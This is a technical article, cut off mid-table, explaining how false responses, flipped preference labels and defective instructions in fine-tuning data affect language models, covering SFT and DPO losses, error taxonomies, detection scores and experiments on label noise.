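# Effects of erroneous instruction-tuning and preference data on language models

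## How language models are fine-tuned, and what counts as an error in the data

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first pretrain the network on a vast body of web pages, academic papers and code. They then fine-tune it to answer requests, using far less data. The fine-tuning data consists of example responses to instructions, and of comparisons that record which of two responses is better. People and other language models produce this data in bulk. Some of the responses are false, and in some of the comparisons the worse response is marked as better, mostly by accident. The effect of these errors on a model depends on the kind of error and on the training step that uses the data.

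### From continuing text to answering questions

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining it repeatedly predicts the next token of a real document, and each step changes its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted one with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. A fine-tuned model answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

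Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, makes most of that difference. Each example pairs an instruction with a response. The instruction might be to calculate the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11, and the response "The mean is 6.8." Write $x$ for the instruction, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the $T$ tokens of the response, and $P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$ after the instruction and the earlier response tokens $y_{<t}$. The loss on one example, which training tries to lower, is the token-level cross-entropy:

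$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token adds nothing to the loss if the model already gives it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Pretraining uses the same formula. The main difference, Lambert explains, is that developers mask the instruction during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to produce responses and not users' questions. The formula treats every response in the dataset as a target, whether it is true or false.

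Preference training instead uses preference comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. For the prompt above, response A might be "The mean is 6.8" and response B a longer answer that shows its working and gives 6.4. The correct label marks A as chosen. Unlike instruction data, comparisons give the model an example of what to avoid. People also often find it easier to judge two answers than to write a good one.

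*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that many later pipelines follow. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for about 13,000 prompts, and ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt for another set of 33,000. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so a ranking of nine yields 36, and one misplaced response can make up to eight of them wrong.

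Much current data has no human rater. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the comparisons used to train one Olmo 3 model. In 125,000 of them, the chosen response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected response from one with 0.6 billion. A GPT model judged another 125,000. The labels in the first group rest on the assumption that the larger model's response is better, so a label is reversed when the small model was right and the large one wrong.

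### Scores, margins and the two preference losses

Most methods that learn from comparisons start from the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, written $r(A)$ for response A when the prompt is fixed, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often a rater prefers one response to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

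Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred. A score gap of 1 raises this to 0.73 for the higher-scored response, and a gap of 3 raises it to 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities. The lower-scored response always has some probability of being preferred, so the model allows for some inconsistency in the labels.

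A reward model estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. With $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, $D$ for the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

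The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A comparison with margin 3 contributes a loss of 0.05, one with margin 0 contributes 0.69, and one with margin −3 contributes 3.05. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, minus a penalty for drifting from where it began:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

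Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the whole response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from the end of instruction tuning. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

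Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The penalized objective has a known best solution for any reward $r$, namely $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. Solving for the reward instead gives

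$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

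The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which comes from the language model itself. The DPO margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

A positive margin means that the chosen response has become more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model, but the rejected response may still be the more probable of the two. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) evaluated a model with 7 billion parameters and $\beta = 0.1$. The implicit reward agreed with the labels on 71.8% of held-out comparisons, but the model gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 49.5%.

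### Errors in responses

The arithmetic example above comes from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instruction examples that an OpenAI model generated. The response correctly adds the numbers to 34, but then divides by 5 and reports 6.4 instead of 6.8. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) collected such cases in *DONKII*, a benchmark of errors in three instruction datasets. Some of the responses are false, like this one. Others don't do what the instruction asked, such as one that gives code to compute an average instead of the average itself, or one that gives a three-letter abbreviation when the instruction asked for two letters. One older dataset gives "Yes" as the answer to whether two sentences about different stock indices are paraphrases.

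In other examples, the instruction is at fault. One instruction is to summarize a *New York Times* article, but it includes only a link, which a text-only model cannot open, and the response summarizes the article anyway. Another is to list ten fruits in three categories, without naming the categories. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count such examples as errors even if the response reads well, because the model should ask for the missing information, and training on these examples rewards making it up.

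The term "error" is best reserved for false or off-task responses and defective instructions, with poor style counted separately. Lambert contrasts two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation. One tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, and the other offers much the same advice with some sympathy. Most people would want the second, but the first contains no false statement, and a model that learns from it picks up its style without any misinformation.

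What counts as an error is not sharply defined, so published error counts depend on the definition each paper uses. *DONKII* counts ungrammatical text and corrupted formatting as errors but excludes toxicity, hallucination and safety. Its expert annotators sometimes missed crucial details and changed their verdicts in discussion. For some examples, they disagreed substantially about what an error is.

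### Errors and disagreements in comparisons

A rater can mislabel a comparison by accident, by misreading a response or clicking the wrong button, and would probably give the right label on a second try. A rater can also choose the wrong response because they did not check the facts. For example, a rater who sees the correct answer, 6.8, with no explanation and a wrong answer, 6.4, with neat working may choose 6.4. Asking the same rater again, or another rater with the same habit, does not help with this second kind of error.

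Some comparisons have no right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, with one response of 356 words and one of 53. Raters who disagree about such a pair differ in taste, and neither label is wrong. In two datasets where several people had rated each pair, the study found diverging preferences in 39% and 24% of pairs. Differences over length contributed to 38% and 44% of those disagreements, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24% (one disagreement can have several causes). The percentages for causes come from the researchers' own reading of small samples, on which they agreed only moderately, so their ordering is more reliable than the exact numbers. They also cover only pairs on which raters disagreed, which excludes cases where every rater missed the same false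 claim and chose the same response.

The level of agreement between labelers therefore doesn't prove whether their labels are correct. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where guessing would give 25%. They attributed this partly to comparisons between similar outputs, on which even careful raters who understand the task the same way disagree. Agreement also depends on the form of the question. Two annotators in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reached an agreement of 0.84 on whether a response was acceptable and 0.72 on which of two responses was better, where the score gave half credit for ties.

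### Random flips and systematic errors

A comparison has a flipped label when its chosen and rejected responses are swapped. The flip rate, $\varepsilon$, is the share of comparisons with flipped labels. In the simplest model, each correct label flips independently with the same probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the two responses contain. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) calls the result $\varepsilon$-mislabeled data. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the labels carry no information.

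This uniform flip model gives a rough way to estimate $\varepsilon$ from agreement rates. If every pair has a right answer and two raters flip independently, they agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. The labelers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed 72.6% of the time, which would put $\varepsilon$ at about 0.16. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that its labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and that taking the most common label of three raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The model predicts a rise to about 78% if labelers and researchers flip at the same rate. The fit is good, but it does not show that the dissenting labels were mistakes, because the same figures would result if, on each pair, one person in six had the opposite taste. The rise is evidence against all the disagreement being on evenly split pairs,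 since taking the most common of three labels would not then have raised agreement.

In real data, flipped labels are probably most common on pairs whose responses are close in quality. Im and Li describe this with a second model, in which the rater picks the truly better response $y_w$ over $y_l$ with probability $\sigma\big((r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l))/\omega\big)$, where $r^*$ is the true score and $\omega$ is the rater's uncertainty. With $\omega = 1$, which is the standard Bradley-Terry model, a pair with a true gap of 4 is mislabeled 2% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 0.5 is mislabeled 38% of the time. Doubling $\omega$ raises these rates to 12% and 44%. Each wrong label on a close pair does less harm, because the two responses are nearly equally good.

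Both models describe errors that occur by chance. A random error is independent of the content, as in uniform flips. A systematic error recurs in the same way on similar inputs, so a model can learn it as a pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, makes the same distinction between random variation and structure that a model can learn. For example, if a rater always prefers the longer response in a dataset where the longer one is better 70% of the time, the flip rate is 30%. But every error falls on a pair where the shorter response is better, so more labels from the same rater only give the model more evidence for the rule "longer is better".

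If a dataset builder uses a bad template to turn an old dataset into instructions, the template can spoil most of the examples for that task. In comparison data, Lambert lists rater biases toward length, certain formatting and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. Some biases come from the instructions given to raters. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when making training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. When those aims conflict, a training label that follows the instructions can still be wrong by the evaluation's standard.

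### How researchers measure the result

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with a known answer that a model gets right. It directly detects a loss of factual accuracy, but only on tasks with checkable answers. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used its models for, and open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

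For open-ended tasks, researchers report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The judge may be a person or, far more cheaply, a language model. AlpacaEval 2, a common test, has about 800 prompts, and GPT-4 compares each response with one that GPT-4 wrote. Model judges favour long responses, so the test also has a length-controlled version, which estimates the effect of length and removes it. Liu and colleagues note that this version ranks models almost exactly as public votes on Chatbot Arena do (a correlation of 0.98). This is good evidence that the test tracks what people prefer, but not that the preferred responses are true, since the voters may not have checked any facts either. The length correction also doesn't adjust for headings, lists or a confident tone.

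Such a judge can hide factual errors because style is visible in every response, while only a few contain a false claim. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model wrong on five more prompts in every hundred, and the judge catches all five. If the model's new, fuller format also wins ten prompts it would otherwise have lost, its win rate against the old version is 55% even though it is less accurate. If the judge misses some of the false claims, the win rate is higher still.

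Human judges are open to the same effect. The labelers of Ouyang and colleagues preferred the outputs of their smallest fine-tuned model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the small model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Zhang and colleagues found that model judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree, and that these judges mark models down for asking for clarification when a prompt is underspecified. Training on defective instructions also teaches models not to ask for clarification.

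The two kinds of score can rank models in opposite orders. Ettinger and colleagues report that Gemma 2 27B beats the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, 39.8 to 26.2. Gemma trails on MATH, a set of competition problems, 51.5 to 92.6, and on GPQA, a set of science questions, 39.9 to 61.8.

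## What is wrong in instruction datasets

The errors in an instruction dataset depend on how its developers obtained the examples. Some developers convert older datasets, such as collections of labelled film reviews, into instructions and responses. Others pay people to write examples, or collect them from forums and wikis. Many now have a language model generate them, which costs much less. The detailed evidence below comes mainly from datasets released between 2021 and 2023. It is partly out of date, because current models write more accurate responses than the models that generated that data, but the ways errors enter have probably changed less.

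### Where the examples come from

A developer converts an older dataset into instruction data by writing a template, which a program fills with each record. Two sentences and the label 1 might become the question "Do these sentences mean the same thing?" with the response "Yes". If the developer misunderstands what the label 1 means, every response for that task is reversed. Programs also cut long inputs to a maximum length, which can remove the passage that a question is about. Two large collections of converted datasets are the Public Pool of Prompts (P3) and Super-NaturalInstructions, which has 1,616 tasks.

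Human writers are more likely to make isolated mistakes, such as misremembering a fact or overlooking a requirement. Their knowledge is also limited. In *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), 17 experienced language experts reviewed 6,000 examples from Alpaca and set aside about 300 because the subject was too specialized. One of these was a request for the chords of an E minor scale.

*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) describes human-written data for a family of Polish language models and how the project tried to prevent such mistakes. Its annotators had degrees in linguistics or other humanities, or in computer science for the technical instructions, and an experienced annotator reviewed their work. Such review reduces errors but does not measure how many remain. The project did not use agreement scores, which it considered unsuitable for most of its tasks, since two people can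 write different but correct responses to the same instruction.

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) introduced the recipe for generating data that Alpaca followed. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight tasks, six human-written and two model-generated, and GPT-3 produced similar new instructions. It then wrote the inputs and responses. A program discarded near-duplicates, instructions that mentioned images or graphs, and responses that only repeated the input, but no step checked whether a response was correct. The resulting dataset had 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.

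The order in which GPT-3 generated inputs and labels also introduced errors. When it wrote the input first, it tended to favour one label. For example, in a task about detecting grammar errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore had it choose the label first and then write a matching input. This makes the labels more balanced, but any input that doesn't fit its label becomes a mislabeled example in the dataset.

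### Six categories of error

Weber-Genzel and colleagues sorted the errors they found in *DONKII* into six categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | Wrong labels, empty responses, answers in the wrong form or to a different question | A question with options A to D has the response "1" |
| Facts and mathematics | False statements, wrong arithmetic, answers that go out of date | The response gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4 instead of 6.8 |
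| Noise | Leftover technical text | The input field of an essay task contains "No input required." |
| Underspecified input | Missing or unclear information | The instruction asks for a tweet about an article but supplies only the words "The article"; the response reports 63 rescued bears |
| Model-modality mismatch | Tasks that need images, tables or web access | The response summarizes a *New York Times* article from a link that the model could not open |
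| Formatting | Missing spaces or corrupted punctuation | The response contains "togotothe" |

The option mismatch comes from a converted dataset, where the template listed the options one way and the stored answers used another. The invented tweet and article summary come from Alpaca. A language model can write a request that refers to an attachment, but it has no attachment to supply, so it then responds to something that doesn't exist. Another Alpaca instruction supplies only the description "Dataset of 500 people" with a variable called income, and the response gives a mean income of $50,000.

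Of the 146 Alpaca errors in the benchmark, 77 are noise, 29 are tasks that need an image or a tool, and only 27 are incorrect outputs, false facts or bad arithmetic. These proportions don't describe Alpaca as a whole, because the researchers sampled from examples that a cleaning project had already changed or removed, and such a project catches noise most easily.

### How much of a generated dataset is wrong

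Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 examples from their own data, each from a different instruction. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of the examples, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the response was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three parts were sound in only 54%. In one defective example from the data, the response to "What is your salary?" was Python code. One of the researchers did all the labeling, and the sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points either way, but a large share of the data was still clearly defective.

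Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference response. The original GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should. Wang and colleagues observed that most of the faulty examples were in the right format or partly correct, so GPT-3 could still learn from them what a response looks like. When a stronger model rewrote all the responses, the fine-tuned GPT-3 did 10% better in human evaluation. The rewritten responses probably differed in style and detail as well as accuracy, so the gain does not measure the effect of the errors alone.

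The review of Alpaca produced a similar figure, but it measures something else. Liu and colleagues at Huawei first excluded 1,088 of the 6,000 examples. The experts then revised 46.8% of the rest, but they were told to revise anything that fell short of a high standard, including responses that were too brief or too cold in tone. Of the revised responses, 43.7% were changed mainly to add depth or explanation, and 6.7% mainly to correct miscalculations, false facts or violations of common sense.

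That 6.7% is about 3% of all the examples that reached the revision stage. It probably underestimates the share of wrong responses, because each response is counted only under its main revision. Another 24.5% of the revisions rewrote the response to be more fluent, relevant or logically consistent, and some of those responses were wrong too. If all of them were, the share would be about 15%. Some instructions were also defective. Among the excluded examples, 41.7% lacked valid content to work on and 6.5% needed images, video or audio. Together, these make up almost 9% of the original 6,000.

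In 2023, open-source contributors began correcting Alpaca in a project called AlpacaDataCleaned. They changed some examples by hand and others with pattern-matching rules. These rules can find an empty response but can't easily find a wrong calculation, such as the Alpaca response that gives the average of 10, 12 and 15 as 12.67 instead of 12.33. Liu and colleagues report that the cleaned data produced a better model, but note that pattern-matching rules cannot reliably detect irrelevant responses or impossible instructions.

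Some defects survived the cleaning. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) annotated 200 examples from each of four generated datasets, including the cleaned Alpaca. One cleaned Alpaca example asks for a description of a photo that isn't there, and the response explains that the model cannot see photos and asks for a description. The researchers count this as an error because nobody could follow the instruction. But a text-only model should respond this way, so the example is much less likely to do harm than one with an invented description.

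Das and colleagues also found more errors among closed questions, which have a specific, objective answer, than among open ones, such as creative tasks. This is partly because readers can prove a closed answer wrong but would rarely call a mediocre story an error. However, users depend most on accuracy when they ask closed questions. In one example, the response wrongly says that someone's keys could not have been on top of a car while they went swimming.

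### Detecting errors from token probabilities

Experts took 129 person-days to review the 6,000 Alpaca examples, so researchers would like a score that puts the likely errors first. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested four such scores on three sets that each contained known errors and known good examples.

They built the first set from P3. They inspected the 20 tasks that looked most suspicious, corrected the faults they found, and then inserted errors in a controlled way. In five tasks, they deleted every response. In three other groups of five tasks, they altered each example with probability one half, by replacing the response with one from a small language model, cutting the prompt to half its length, or swapping in another example's response. This gave 12,237 errors and the same number of originals.

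The other two sets contain natural errors. Super-NaturalInstructions went through public peer review, so the researchers compared the early and final versions of each task. They found 455 tasks in which at least one response had changed. In 17 of these, all three annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples contained an error, which gave 585 errors and 1,088 good examples. For Alpaca, the researchers took 300 examples that were missing from the cleaned version and paired each with the most similar cleaned example. They kept a pair only if all three annotators agreed, after discussion, that one example was clearly better.

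All four scores use the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of the response while it trains on the dataset. Let $p_{e,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ in training epoch $e$ (one pass through the data), $T$ the number of tokens and $E$ the number of epochs. Let $q_{e,t}$ be the highest probability that the model gives to any other token at the same position. The scores are perplexity (PPL), negative average probability ($P_\mu$), negative minimum probability ($P_{\min}$) and the area under the margin (AUM), where "margin" refers to two tokens and not to two responses:

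$$\text{PPL} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{e,t}\Big), \qquad P_\mu = -\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_{e,t}$$

$$P_{\min} = -\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\min_{t}\,p_{e,t}, \qquad \text{AUM} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(q_{e,t}-p_{e,t}\big)$$

A higher score marks a more suspicious example. The scores can disagree. Suppose one response has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and another has four tokens at 0.5. The first has the higher perplexity (3.4 against 2) and the lower minimum probability, so both scores rank it as more suspicious. But its average probability is higher (0.68 against 0.5), so $P_\mu$ ranks the second as more suspicious.

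The researchers measured each ranking by its average precision, which is 100% if every error comes before every good example. A random ranking's score is about equal to the share of errors in the set. They trained T5 models of four sizes, from 60 million to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the best result across the four sizes, in percent.

| Dataset | Errors | Random ranking | $P_\mu$ | PPL | $P_{\min}$ | AUM |
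|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | synthetic | 50.0 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 58.6 | 53.6 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | natural | 34.9 | 48.1 | 33.4 | 34.5 | 34.1 |
| Alpaca | natural | 45.1 | 55.4 | 54.5 | 51.3 | 51.4 |

Average token probability did best on all three datasets. It beat chance by 34 points on the synthetic errors, but only by 13 and 10 points on the natural ones. Even these gains depend on choosing the right model size, which requires labeled errors. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the smallest model's average probabilities gave 30.3%, below chance. The other three scores did not beat chance there at any model size.

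Weber-Genzel and colleagues note that synthetic errors are generally easier to detect than real ones, and the way the datasets were built suggests why. A response taken from another example is unrelated to its prompt, so a model assigns it a low probability. But a language model generated Alpaca's wrong responses because they were probable continuations, so another language model is likely to assign them a high probability too. In converted datasets, the model can learn a fault that recurs throughout a task during training, after which the faulty tokens are no longer improbable.

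The scores also measure only the response, so they detect a defect in the instruction indirectly, if at all. $P_\mu$ reached 89.4% on P3 for errors in the response but only 68.0% for shortened prompts, with chance at 50% in both cases. On the 77 noisy Alpaca examples, it was barely better than chance.

Recurring faults are easier to find by scoring whole tasks. When the researchers took the median score over each task's examples in Super-NaturalInstructions, average precision rose from 48.1% to 69.3%. Perplexity was the best score this time. The improvement is smaller than it looks because each of the 17 tasks has one faulty and one corrected version, which probably puts chance near 50%.

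### A small test of the damage

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether the errors mattered by training two T5 models with 3 billion parameters, each on 6,985 examples across 117 tasks. About 8% of the first model's examples were erroneous. For the second model, the researchers replaced these with corrected examples from the same tasks. On unseen tasks, the model trained with errors scored 35.7% on ROUGE-L and the other scored 35.9%. The model trained with errors also correctly answered some of the questions for which it had seen wrong answers in training.

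This result comes from only one pair of models at a low error rate. When Das and colleagues corrupted half of the examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, the resulting model did get worse. The test also used only unseen tasks, so it could easily miss a fault that a model had learned for one kind of request. T0, an earlier model trained on P3, has such a fault. One P3 template asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and every response to it in the training data was empty. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave the published 3-billion-parameter T0 a prompt in that form, it always returned an empty response.

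## How wrong answers in instruction data change a model

T0 learned to return an empty response to one form of question because every training example of that form had an empty response. But Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that a T5 model trained with errors in 8% of its examples scored about as well as one trained on corrected data. Much of the difference comes from whether the errors agree with each other. Consistent errors can replace the correct answer, which usually remains the most probable one when the errors conflict.

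### What the loss does with conflicting answers

Suppose a dataset contains the same question many times with different answers, and let $q(a)$ be the share of examples with answer $a$. The average cross-entropy loss on that question is

$$-\sum_a q(a)\log P_\theta(a) \;=\; H(q) + \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[q\,\|\,P_\theta\big]$$

Here $P_\theta(a)$ is the model's probability for the whole answer, and $H(q) = -\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$ depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $P_\theta(a) = q(a)$ for every answer, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the data.

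Suppose that 30% of the answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are wrong in each of two datasets. In one, the wrong answers are spread evenly over ten cities, and in the other, they are all Sydney. The optimum gives Canberra a probability of 70% in both cases. A model that samples from its probabilities is then wrong 30% of the time, and a model that always picks the most probable answer is always right. The two datasets have different effects only when the share of wrong answers is higher.

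| Wrong answers | Canberra | Each of ten scattered cities | Sydney, if all errors agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 30% |
| 60% | 40% | 6% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 90% |

If a share $w$ of answers is wrong and spread evenly over $K$ alternatives, the correct answer remains the most common as long as $1-w > w/K$, or $w < K/(K+1)$. That limit is 91% for ten alternatives and 50% for one, as in a yes-or-no question, where all errors give the same answer.

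Models write one token at a time, so different wrong answers can still share a token at a particular step. If 60% of the answers are wrong and all of those begin with "The", a model that always picks the most probable token will begin with "The" too. By contrast, most of the tokens in a worked solution with one mistake are still correct.

### Why similar prompts matter

Few prompts in a real instruction dataset occur more than once, and the *Self-Instruct* pipeline removed near-duplicates. But the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, so a training step on one restaurant review also changes the probabilities of the model's answers for other reviews. The model therefore averages across the answers to similar prompts. If it could fit each example separately, it would reproduce every wrong answer when given that example's prompt.

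As a rough picture, suppose a model labels a review as positive or negative by taking the majority label of the 25 most similar training reviews. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the majority is wrong 0.04% of the time. This rises to 1.7% when 30% of the labels are wrong, and to 15% when 40% are. With unlimited data, the majority would always be correct if fewer than 50% of the labels were wrong, but with a limited number of similar examples, errors start below that level and increase quickly.

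In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested frequency matching directly. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one dataset, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. He then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability of that solution and every wrong solution his error generator could produce. Frequency matching predicts that this share will be 50%.

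A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the time when the errors in its training data were random, and 48.8% when they followed a consistent rule. With four random errors for each correct solution, it still gave the correct one 36% of the time, whereas matching the frequencies in the data would give 20%. In a further test with the consistent rule, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution between 49.3% and 50.7% of the time, so greater size did not help.

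The 86-million-parameter model also solved more new problems after training with random errors, 52.8% against 35.5%. Frequency matching therefore describes the effect of consistent errors well but somewhat overstates the harm from random ones. Krestnikov tried to show that random errors do less harm because they are harder to compress, but neither of his two experiments supported that explanation.

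A model can learn an error that varies from problem to problem. When one digit of the problem determined which wrong solution appeared, the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%, although it remained more probable than that particular wrong solution. A rule that corrupted only the first multiplication left the correct solution with a higher share, 55.6%, even though the error was consistent. These results come from a single-author preprint on synthetic mathematics. Pretrained models have an advantage over the models tested, because they often know the correct answer before fine-tuning begins.

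### Early learning and memorization

During training, an example's influence depends on how badly the model predicts it. If the target token has probability $p$, the loss pushes up that token's score (before the model converts scores into probabilities) with a force of $1-p$. Early on, the correct examples push in a common direction, while random errors push in many directions and largely cancel out. Once the model predicts the correct examples well, the errors can have more influence. For example, if 90 correct answers have reached a probability of 0.95 and 10 wrong ones are still at 0.01, the correct answers push with a total force of 4.5 and the wrong ones with 9.9, so further training mostly fits individual errors.

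*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found that models learn clean patterns first and memorize errors later. In BERT, an older language model, researchers had distinguished three phases: fitting, settling and memorization. Stopping training before the last phase is a simple defence against memorizing errors.

This order does not always hold. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), a model trained on arithmetic with some wrong labels quickly reached 100% accuracy on its training data, but its accuracy on new problems did not improve much until later. It memorized the wrong labels faster than the correct ones. Larger models memorized faster overall. Pretraining may explain the difference, since a model that has already learned the correct pattern does not have to learn it during fine-tuning.

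More epochs give a model more time to memorize, and accuracy may not reveal it. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that, at a low learning rate, perplexity on test answers was fairly low after 10 epochs but reached 16 after 20. Test accuracy stayed above 70%, even though the model now gave low probabilities to the reference answers.

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix of size $d \times k$, the addition is the product of a $d \times r$ matrix and an $r \times k$ matrix, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ and $k$. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) argues that this addition cannot memorize arbitrary labels for far more examples than its $r(d+k-r)$ degrees of freedom. That limit is too high to rule out memorization of a typical instruction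 dataset. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 16$, it is about 131,000 for a single matrix, more than twice the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, and developers usually adapt many matrices at once.

The experimental evidence that LoRA protects a model from training errors is mixed. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found that LoRA memorized significantly less of its training data than full fine-tuning did. But in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, LoRA gave no protection when 40% of sentiment labels were reversed. GPT-2 scored 75.5% after full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA. Adapters such as LoRA may make a model memorize fewer individual errors without preventing a general shift toward the wrong label, which requires no memorization.

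### Wrong answers, typing errors and bad grammar

That GPT-2 result comes from a larger comparison of three kinds of error. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B to classify reviews, answer questions about a passage and translate English into French. They used 10,000 training examples for each of the first two tasks and 20,000 for translation.

They reversed the sentiment label, or replaced the answer or translation with one from another example, in 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples. In separate runs they left the answers unchanged and misspelled about 10% of the words in the input, or introduced grammatical errors such as "the food were terrible". The scores below are accuracy for sentiment, word overlap (F1) for questions, and similarity to a reference translation (BLEU) for translation.

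| Task | Model | Clean data | 20% wrong answers | 30% wrong answers | 40% wrong answers | 40% misspelled inputs | 40% ungrammatical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
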